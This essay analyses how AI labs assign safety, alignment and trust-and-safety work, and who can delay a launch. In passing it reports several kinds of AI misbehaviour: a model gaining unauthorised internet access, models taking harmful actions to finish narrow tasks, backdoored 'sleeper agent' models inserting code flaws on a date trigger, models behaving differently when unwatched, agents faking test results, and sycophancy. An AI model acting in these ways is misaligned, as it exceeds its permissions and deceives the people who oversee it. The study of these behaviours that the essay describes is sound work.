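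Sworn testimony from a committee chair is good evidence that these groups existed in spring 2026. The figure of 200 is harder to use because The Verge's account doesn't break it down by team, so the alignment team might have had 20 people or 100. The account also gives no earlier figure for comparison and doesn't make clear whether the count includes contractors or people who work on safety only part of the time. If OpenAI still had the roughly 3,000 staff that The Information had counted, about one in fifteen worked on safety by Kolter's definition.

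His answer about the dissolved teams is also vague. He said "some" of the research continued elsewhere, which is consistent with Campbell's experience of not finding a place for hers. To know how much was lost, someone would have to check which individual projects still had staff a year later.

### Safety and research under one executive

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left OpenAI. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Wired report on the reorganisation that came with his departure. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent one.

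The 2023 categories had blurred so much that Heidecke's job covered far more than preventing misuse of ChatGPT. He had worked on model alignment, on using written rules as rewards in training, and on Preparedness's tests for dangerous capabilities.

According to Stan, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. An outsider can't tell from a reporting line how much anyone's daily work changed, and an engineer who builds classifiers may do the same work as before. A reporting line matters more when people disagree, because it determines who hears the disagreement and who settles it.

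### The dispute over whether Preparedness still exists

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the denial to the top of its article on the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report at that point. Engadget's article, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), repeated news reported elsewhere, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

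The two sides agree on a lot. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's spokesperson likewise said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. OpenAI tracks these three categories under the 2025 version of its framework, so each still had someone in charge. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

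The two accounts differ on whether these people still make up a team, but both could describe the same organisation chart. If the three leaders meet every week, share staff and produce a joint assessment, OpenAI is right to say that Preparedness survives. If each works within a different team and deals with the others mainly through Jain, "disbanded" is a reasonable description. The reason for the change is less certain than the change itself. Constantin wrote that OpenAI called it streamlining before a public share offering, but the denial that The Next Web printed doesn't address motive.

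Under the 2023 framework, Preparedness had to measure known risks, look for "unknown unknowns" (dangers that fit none of the categories), and combine everything in one monthly report. Someone responsible only for biology has no particular reason to do the last two. If someone at OpenAI still does both, the company has kept most of what mattered about the team, whether or not it kept the name. The spokesperson's statement doesn't mention either task, Scandinaro, or a head of Preparedness.

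### Changes since August

OpenAI kept using the framework. On 1 September it announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The post covers robustness against misuse by attackers as well as alignment and monitoring. So people at OpenAI were still running the tests and applying the thresholds, whatever the company called their team.

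In November OpenAI let outsiders do some of its safety evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on talking to employees, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

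Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Outside assessors have an advantage over internal teams because OpenAI doesn't decide their promotions. But the company controls what they can see and can end a pilot.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after the assessors' programme, divides safety work by stages in a model's life. During research, staff contain models in closed test environments. When employees start using a model, staff test its alignment and monitor it closely. When customers gain access, staff protect against "misuse and misalignment at scale". In 2023 OpenAI mostly divided these problems between teams. Dividing the work by stage makes more sense for agents, because the same monitoring system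 may have to catch both a criminal customer and a model acting on its own. This approach also makes it harder for outsiders to see how much effort goes into each problem.

### Should safety staff work inside the research organisation?

People who train a model make safety decisions long before anyone tests the finished product, because they choose the data, the practice tasks and the behaviour to reward. A safety researcher who works with them can object to a reward that encourages cheating before the model learns to cheat. A researcher on a separate evaluation team may discover the problem months later, when fixing it could mean repeating part of the training. Safety staff in the same organisation can also use any tools researchers build, such as a monitor for agents during training, without negotiating for access.

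OpenAI made a version of this argument when it launched Preparedness. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as saying that it was founded on "tightly coupling science and engineering" and would take the same approach to safety. OpenAI wanted to learn from real use of its models and apply the lessons to new risks.

The problem with this arrangement is that one executive is responsible for both research progress and safety. Suppose a safety researcher wants another month to investigate why a model hides its mistakes, but the research schedule allows only a week. If safety and research were separate organisations, their heads would have to take the disagreement to someone more senior. When both report to Glaese, she can settle it herself, and the board may never hear about it. She might well choose the extra month, but the safeguard depends on her judgement and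 on how her own bosses measure her success.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for about eleven days in September 2026, two months after the merger, which is some evidence that a merged organisation can stop work. It paused only after a model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have, so the pause is better evidence that OpenAI will respond to an incident than that it will act on a warning.

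A separate team has a stronger claim to independence, and it can be responsible for the risks as a whole. Constantin's main objection to the August arrangement was that no single team had that responsibility any more. This matters because risks can combine. For example, the cybersecurity lead might find that a model is very good at breaking into systems but controllable under supervision, while alignment researchers find that it sometimes behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Each result might be tolerable alone, but together they would mean that the model could break into systems when it believes it is unobserved. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact.

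Jain arguably still has the whole picture at OpenAI, and a single person with authority may be worth more than a team that can only write reports. However, she was also running Safety Systems, which builds the guardrails. Someone in that position has to both manage the organisation and judge whether its protections are good enough.

Another reply is that separation never gave OpenAI's safety teams much power. Superalignment had its own leaders and a promise of 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, but the company closed it within a year. The Safety Advisory Group could only advise. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued in 2023 that Preparedness, the advisory group, leadership and the board should each have a veto over risky releases. It compared OpenAI's plan with the Challenger disaster, in which engineers could advise against the shuttle's launch but couldn't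 stop it.

Companies can also bypass a review body. Campbell testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she thought the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low.

Even a separate team inside a company is only partly independent. After Madry's 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that an advisory group consisting only of OpenAI employees would reflect the kind of people who choose to work there. Madry agreed that this could lead to groupthink and said the company also wanted outside auditors. The embedded assessors came almost three years later.

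The arguments for embedding are most convincing for people who change the model, such as those who design rewards or train it to refuse, because they need to be involved early and have the same tools as everyone else. People who judge whether the model is safe enough have a stronger case for separation, since they need to deliver bad news without worrying about the schedule. OpenAI's 2023 plan came fairly close to this division. Preparedness measured risks and other teams reduced them, but the plan gave Preparedness no power to stop a release.

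### Who is responsible on paper

Regulators have begun to require companies to assign responsibility for these risks. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The framework assigns responsibility mainly to companies and boards. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. OpenAI Ireland Limited's board of directors oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes.

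OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions. The new document lists people who may propose changes to it, including the Head of Safety Systems, the Head of Preparedness, the general counsel and the chief compliance officer. OpenAI's legal staff run the process. The Foundation's safety and security committee and the Irish company's board review important changes.

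OpenAI also promises to publish a record of any material change to the document within 30 days. A record showing that it had removed the Head of Preparedness could help settle the August dispute, but OpenAI would publish one only if it considered the change material. The job title alone wouldn't prove much, since a company can keep a head of Preparedness who no longer has a team.

The EU code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes into more detail about who should do what. AI companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security separates four responsibilities. A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages severe risks. Executives who run the activities that create those risks, such as a head of research, are responsible for managing them. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer,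 supports and monitors that work and must not also be in charge of research or product development. Internal or external auditors check whether the whole system is adequate. The company also has to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The code therefore allows embedding and separation in the same company. Glaese's position fits the second of these responsibilities well, because whoever runs research should answer for the dangers it creates. Under the code's rule on research and product development, she could not also be the executive who monitors how well the company handles those dangers. OpenAI could give that job to someone outside her organisation, such as the chief compliance officer. OpenAI's governance framework doesn't name anyone for the job, so outsiders can't check whether the person doing it is independent of research.

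## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI assign safety work

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety teams largely by whether a person or a model was at fault. Anthropic instead mostly separates the people who protect its products from the people who study its models. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers also work on misuse if the possible harm is severe.

### Anthropic's Safeguards organisation

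Safeguards is the part of Anthropic most like a platform's trust-and-safety department. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the team employs engineers, data scientists, product specialists and threat investigators alongside policy and enforcement staff. When the policy staff consider how people might misuse Claude, they look at physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, and harm to a person's autonomy. They use these five categories to think about how likely and how widespread a harm would be, not to calculate a score.

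Safeguards can change a product before launch. When Anthropic was preparing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, testers found that it could help people produce and spread spam. Before the release, staff built new detection methods and a way to switch off the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

Safeguards also advises Anthropic's fine-tuning teams. It consulted ThroughLine, a crisis-support startup, about conversations on self-harm and passed the advice to the training team, so that the model would neither refuse to discuss the subject nor misread what the user wants. The two groups therefore share the work of training a model to refuse, and a mistaken refusal may result from the policy, the training or both.

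Anthropic's job posting *Product Manager, Safeguards* suggests that much of the Safeguards team's work depends on what other teams launch, as is usual for a trust-and-safety team. The manager would build protections for new features from the research teams and for new products from the product teams. Those protections have to work in Anthropic's own app, in its interface for developers and on other companies' cloud services. The manager also has to separate what a first version needs from what would be ideal.

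The Threat Intelligence team investigates the worst cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from surveillance and fraud to biological misuse. It also covers illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Distillation threatens Anthropic's business as well as public safety, so some of the team's work would make sense even for a company with no interest in AI risk. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is.

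Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that Anthropic was still advertising in July 2026 for analysts to prevent nuclear, chemical and biological harm.

### Alignment researchers and internal reviewers

Anthropic's alignment team also helps shape the product. It tests models for unexpected behaviour and works on the persona that Claude presents to users, according to Anthropic's *Alignment*. If a customer asks about poisons for a detective novel, the answer may reflect both the usage policy, which Safeguards writes, and alignment research into what a helpful and honest assistant would do.

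A separate group, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what Anthropic's models can do and tries to anticipate what comes next. Its results matter to both Safeguards and alignment researchers. If a model can break into a well-defended network, Safeguards has to worry about criminals using it to do that, and alignment researchers have to worry about the model doing it unprompted.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team checks other people's safety work. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the team's leader explained its role under an earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Staff who evaluated a model wrote a report on its capabilities. If the results called for safeguards, they also wrote a report on those. The policy required Anthropic to ask internal teams for feedback on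 both reports, and Alignment Stress-Testing was responsible for that review.

The team's leader called it a "second line of defense". The people who ran the tests and built the protections were the first line, and the reviewers looked for flaws in their work. The reviewers only gave feedback, while the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on training and release. The reviewers also worked for the company they were reviewing, though they had not built the protections. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the team's formal duty may have changed.

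The same team deliberately builds models that misbehave so that it can study them. It calls them "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where researchers give mice a disease in order to study it. The best-known example is "sleeper agents", models that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Training the models to be helpful, honest and harmless did not remove the behaviour.

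Model organisms are useful to reviewers in two ways. If Anthropic argues that its protections make a model safe, the team can check whether the same reasoning would lead it to approve a model it knows is dangerous. If nobody can construct a good safety argument for advanced models, Anthropic can use the model organisms as concrete evidence for pausing. Reviewing a content classifier is quite different, because testers can try known jailbreaks and count how many succeed.

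### The Safeguards Research Team

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, created in 2025, doesn't fit neatly into either trust and safety or alignment. Anthropic announced the team on its Alignment Science Blog after releasing Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against jailbreaks. The team started with nine named researchers under Mrinank Sharma and planned to study resistance to jailbreaks, automated red teaming, and monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment".

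The researchers would work closely with the broader Safeguards organisation, which maintains the user policies and runs the protections around deployed models. They expected this to help them learn quickly whether their methods worked. For example, if a monitor did well in experiments but sent enforcement staff too many false alarms, the staff would notice within days. The team also hoped to identify early signs of misalignment that researchers who only see laboratory tests could miss.

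Monitoring is a sensible place to combine trust-and-safety and alignment work. If a monitoring system detects an agent downloading a password file, staff need to know whether the user asked for it, which would make it a misuse case, or whether the model may be misaligned. Separate teams could each investigate only half of the incident, or each assume the other was handling it.

The arrangement could also pull researchers towards work on misuse. Two of the team's three announced topics, jailbreaks and automated red teaming, mainly concern people attacking the model. Jailbreaks are an immediate problem for a company with customers, and progress on them is easier to measure than progress on misalignment. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report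 them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. A comparable target for misalignment would be much harder to set, because no group of outsiders can count a model's hidden aims.

Sharma resigned in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement still names him as the team leader, and the company's current list of research teams includes Alignment and the Frontier Red Team but not Safeguards Research. Neither page names a successor, so it isn't clear who leads the team now or whether it still has the same form.

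### Two gates in November 2026

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. To improve its security and alignment, it had also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Its chief executive announced both decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

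News coverage sometimes conflated the hold on general release with the training delay. Eadicicco (2026) reported the hold in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026) described the training delay under a headline about release, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Anthropic could meet either condition without meeting the other. If by January it had much better filters but was still unhappy with its alignment work, it could release a model it had already trained but could not start training the next one. If the alignment work went well but the filter work did not, it could start training the next model but could not put its newest finished model on general release.

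The timing fits the risks, since customers can misuse a model only after release, while a misaligned model is inside the company well before then. Amodei's essay also treats the risks separately. Whether someone can misuse a model to build a weapon depends on the safeguards and how the developer tests them, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well researchers can see its internal workings, and whether the company is willing to withhold it.

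Security is harder to divide this way. The training delay was partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters, so securing them prevents misuse. But this work belongs with the training gate because the weights can be stolen as soon as training begins. Weight security could also help stop a misaligned model from copying itself out of the company.

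The security incidents earlier in the year show why filters alone would be too narrow a condition. Testers had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards for those exercises. Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. A better filter for customers would have fixed none of these. Amodei said, however, that no incident had prompted the training delay.

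*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had. The quoted passage doesn't define that standard, so outsiders couldn't use the passage to check in January whether Anthropic had met it. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei could extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

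A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. This suspicion is reasonable, and a start date alone can't rule it out. Another commenter pointed out that the company was also making sacrifices, such as moving researchers from building models to safety work.

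The staff moves are better evidence of a change in priorities. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that train and run its models. It was moving over a hundred more. In an earlier round, product engineers and pretraining researchers had moved to work that included security, privacy and safeguards, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security targets before it could return, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

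In these cases, the labs moved people from products to safety work, the opposite of crowding out. Alignment research may not have gained as much as security or filtering did, because an engineer who has built payment systems can probably help secure a network fairly quickly but may take far longer to produce useful research on deception.

Amodei also described a smaller third gate, in which Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days if the model is significantly more powerful. The other two gates don't cover this use, because the model has finished training and no customer is involved.

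### Google DeepMind's division by severity

Google DeepMind announced an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment in February 2024, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024). Wiggers reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment* that it combined existing teams with a new one for AGI safety. Its leader was Anca Dragan, a computer science professor at Berkeley who had worked at the self-driving car company Waymo.

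The other teams built safeguards into Gemini, Google's main family of models. Their near-term priorities included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and avoiding the amplification of bias, according to a news story reproduced on cur.at. These concerns are familiar to platform moderators. Google had put this work in the same organisation, under the same leader, as research on AI systems that didn't yet exist.

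In a recruitment post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, the AGI Safety and Alignment team describes itself as Google DeepMind's main team for technical work on "severe harms from AI systems". One half, AGI Alignment, studies how people can supervise very capable models and what happens inside them. The other half, Frontier Safety, develops and applies the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as its executive sponsor.

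Shah, Dragan and Seb Farquhar had given a similar account in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, their overview of the team's work on existential risk covered interpretability, supervision of capable models and tests for dangerous capabilities.

"Severe harms" includes harm that people cause deliberately. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside list of the company's safety work, lists a Mitigations team whose example tasks are banning accounts, training models to refuse and making them resist jailbreaks. It also lists a Loss of Control team, which tests models for misalignment and works on containing them. Safeguards handles account bans at Anthropic, and the platform safety teams handled them at OpenAI. At Google DeepMind, some of the people who work on account bans have interpretability researchers as close colleagues.

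So a request for help with a biological weapon concerns Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, even though the adversary is a person, while dangerous advice about a child's fever concerns the people who build Gemini's everyday safeguards. This division lets the same experts consider every route to a catastrophe, whether it starts with a terrorist or with the model. It works less well for small signs of a large problem. A coding agent that fakes its test results does little damage each time, so the Gemini teams might treat the faking as a product defect, while an alignment researcher would want to know whether the model deceives people in other situations.

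### Google's responsibility team leaves DeepMind

Google's April 2024 memo *Building for our AI future* also announced that Responsible AI teams from its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, which looks after Google's products as a whole and where the company was investing in testing AI systems. Google presented both moves as ways to make responsibility clearer.

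In August 2026 Google decided to move its AI Responsibility team, about 90 people, from DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division in charge of lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also credits the Journal, so it adds little independent confirmation.

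Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and make it harder to see what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a related worry that the team would be less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said its direction would not change. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the team would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing resources and its headcount, and could still publish research. Google said bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over its models and products.

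The staff's worry about access seems well founded, and Google's 2024 memo supports it. If responsible AI staff benefited from being near the people who build the models, then testers lose something by moving away from those people. King's assurances cover formal access, but a tester may learn more from a chat with a Gemini engineer than from a shared database.

Leaving DeepMind could make the team more independent of the people who want to ship Gemini. But the team's new managers deal with governments and have their own reasons to prefer good news, especially about weapons risks that might lead to regulation, so the move may replace one conflict of interest with another.

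Teams that work on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, a brief summary that gives no references. If that is right, AGI Safety and Alignment presumably stays too. Two groups that deal with weapons risks would report to different parts of Google, and the Frontier Safety staff might need the other group's test results to apply their own framework.

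In the same month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, replaced Demis Hassabis as head of DeepMind, and Hassabis became chair, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were "in good hands with Koray and the leads". A safety researcher at DeepMind who wants to hold back a Gemini model will therefore probably have to persuade Kavukcuoglu, who is also responsible for getting it finished.

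### Meta and xAI

Meta already ran one of the world's largest content moderation operations when it began building AI models, so it had less need to recruit trust-and-safety staff from elsewhere. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the generative AI product group. Meta said the staff who moved would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

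In August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta rulebook that permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rulebook, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed those passages.

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which are mainly misuse risks. It left the final judgement to senior decision-makers. Meta had alignment staff by early 2026, when Summer Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds its most advanced models.

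At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the written plan differs sharply from former staff's accounts. The company's August 2025 risk framework covered both malicious use and loss of control, and proposed a "risk owner" for each major danger. It also set a low bar for honesty before release, requiring only that a model lie less than half the time on a test that pressures it to lie.

In January 2026 CNN reported that three people had left xAI's already small safety team, including the head of product safety and the person in charge of safety in the later stages of training. The next month an anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company. The named departures are firmer evidence, because the former employee may be bitter or may have seen only part of the company. They show that xAI had people in these jobs, but not whether it has replaced them.

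### Who can actually delay a launch

The table compares the companies on four jobs. The entries for Meta and xAI rest on older and thinner evidence than the others.

| Company | Who writes policy for users | Who trains refusals | Who studies misalignment | Who can delay a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Platform safety teams; the model policy team develops the Model Spec | Safety Systems and the model policy team | Alignment team | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a board committee |
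| Anthropic | Safeguards | Fine-tuning teams, with Safeguards | Alignment team, including Alignment Stress-Testing; Safeguards Research works on monitoring | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the older policy |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Mitigations for severe harms; Gemini safety teams for everyday ones | AGI Safety and Alignment | A corporate governance body that Google's framework does not name |
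| Meta | Legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the 2025 chatbot rules | Unclear | An alignment group in Meta Superintelligence Labs | Senior decision-makers, under the 2025 framework |
| xAI | Unclear | A post-training safety team, at least until January 2026 | Unclear; the 2025 framework proposed a risk owner for loss of control | Unclear |

The last column is the least reliable because companies describe who reviews a model much more readily than what happens when a reviewer objects. None of the safety teams in the table has a published right to stop a release on its own.

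Companies can also change their written safety commitments before they are needed. Anthropic's policy once committed it to pause development of more powerful models if suitable safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the company dropped that commitment in 2026. Later that year, Anthropic delayed training anyway. Both decisions were up to the company's leaders, and someone relying on the old policy would have wrongly thought the rule was still binding, while a reader of the new one might not have expected a delay.

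A lab's published team structure is a fairly good guide to what people work on. Anthropic, for example, has reason to describe jobs accurately in its postings, because badly wrong descriptions would soon annoy new staff. Published structure is much less useful for learning who prevails in a disagreement, which outsiders can judge only from cases in which a safety team objected and the company either changed its plans or didn't. Kolter's testimony that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model comes close to such a case. Amodei's announcement is weaker evidence because it shows that he was willing to accept a delay, but not whether Safeguards or the alignment team had asked for one, or for a longer one.

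## What departing researchers said, and what interview studies found

Much of the evidence that products crowd out alignment research comes from people who quit. The most quoted is Jan Leike, who wrote when he left OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five other researchers left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind over the next two years and published their reasons, but most of them had different complaints. Only Leike said that alignment research had run short of a particular resource. In interview studies, people doing related work at other technology companies describe similar pressure from product launches, though few of them did alignment research.

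### Leike and the shortage of compute

Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment and co-led Superalignment, the team to which the company had promised a fifth of its computing power. He explained his departure in posts on X on 17 May 2024, days after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model. According to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024), he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities, "until we finally reached a breaking point."

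Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, quotes the most specific part of the complaint, that Leike's team had been "struggling for compute" in recent months. Alignment researchers train and test models, so a team without enough computing power runs fewer experiments. The complaint about compute fits the definition of crowding out better than anything the other five said.

But Leike didn't say who got the compute instead. His line about products concerned "safety culture and processes", and OpenAI could have used the compute to serve ChatGPT's customers, train its next model or do other research. He also didn't blame the people who police misuse. In the same posts, he wanted OpenAI to put more of its effort into monitoring, preparedness, security and societal impact as well as alignment. He thought the company was neglecting nearly every kind of safety work, but he didn't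 say that one kind had taken resources from another.

Sam Altman replied the same day that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do". A day later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a longer statement, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* prints in full. They pointed to the work that went into releasing GPT-4 safely, to better monitoring for abuse since then, and to the Preparedness Framework. They wrote that future systems that act on users' behalf would need "an enormous amount of foundational work", including on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models whose work they can't easily check). They added that it would be fine if meeting OpenAI's safety standards delayed a release.

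They also took credit for raising awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities, calling early for international governance, and helping to develop ways to assess AI systems for catastrophic risks. But they did not mention compute. A company can do all of this and get better at catching abusive customers while its alignment researchers are short of compute, so the statement could be entirely true without addressing his complaint.

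Neowin read the statement as an argument that safety testing works best on real products during development, rather than on a hypothetical future AI. That position is reasonable for problems that show up in products, but less reassuring for a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being watched.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also worked on alignment, gave a different account. Fortune (2024) reported that he left in August 2024 for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone. Schulman wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Both men may have been right about their own time there. Leike had embarrassed the company in May, which gave its leaders strong reason to treat alignment researchers better over the summer. Schulman may also have wanted to leave on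 good terms.

### Brundage and the time to do research

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there, most recently as its senior adviser on AGI readiness. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he didn't have time for research topics he thought important and found it hard to publish everything he wanted to. He thought it reasonable for a company to restrict publication and had helped write OpenAI's policies on it, but for him the limits had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased about the industry, and to be seen that way.

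Of the six, this comes closest to a complaint about staff time, but Brundage was talking about his own time. He didn't say that OpenAI had moved him or his colleagues onto products. His teams had done a lot of work on launches, including starting OpenAI's programme for outside red teamers and leading the work on its first system cards, the reports on a model's risks that a lab publishes at release. He listed these among their achievements rather than as distractions from research.

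News stories often quoted Brundage's statement that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. It reads less like an accusation in context, because Brundage thought OpenAI's leaders would agree with it, and he distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He still advised most people who could work at OpenAI to do so, especially on safety and security.

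Brundage thought that AI companies in general would give safety too little attention unless forced to do more, because each expects the others to cut corners and can't check whether they have. His examples of corner-cutting ranged from biased or made-up answers to catastrophic risks. If he is right, competition reduces the attention companies give to both everyday product safety and long-term research, so trust-and-safety and alignment teams share a problem.

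When he left, OpenAI offered his next project funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones. OpenAI would have no right to review what he published. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the offer might compromise his independence. It might also be a reason to discount his warmer remarks about OpenAI slightly, though he disclosed it himself.

### Adler and the race between labs

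Steven Adler spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety work for product launches and for speculative long-term systems. He left in late 2024 and announced his departure in January 2025. He wrote on X that "no lab has a solution to AI alignment today" and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

When Adler worried about time, he meant the years left before somebody builds AGI, not a launch for which OpenAI had skipped tests. He argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible has to keep up with rivals that may cut corners, so all of them speed up. On this view, a lab that moved half its product engineers to alignment would still be under pressure to release its next model quickly. He wanted labs to be candid about the regulation needed to stop this.

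On the day Adler posted, Altman was responding to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that seemed to have matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Altman called the competition "invigorating" and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. His response illustrated Adler's point well, though he wasn't answering Adler. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by six weeks is some evidence that a lab can slow down on its own, at least briefly.

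### Sharma and the question of authority

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which covered misuse and misalignment, until 9 February 2026. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints his resignation letter. The title comes from the letter's most quoted sentence, but Sharma wrote that the peril came from many connected crises, not just AI or bioweapons.

His criticism of Anthropic takes up part of one sentence. He wrote that he had seen how hard it is for people to let their values govern their actions, in himself, in wider society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He didn't say what the pressures were or what people had set aside. He might have meant a rushed launch, a research project that lost its staff, or something less concrete.

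The rest of the letter doesn't suggest that Sharma's research had lost out to products. He wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic. He had studied sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter its users), developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into production. The week before he left, he and his co-authors published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found cases in which Claude endorsed users' beliefs that someone was persecuting them, and others in which it wrote personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Anthropic would probably not have let them publish the study if it were determined to protect its product from its own researchers.

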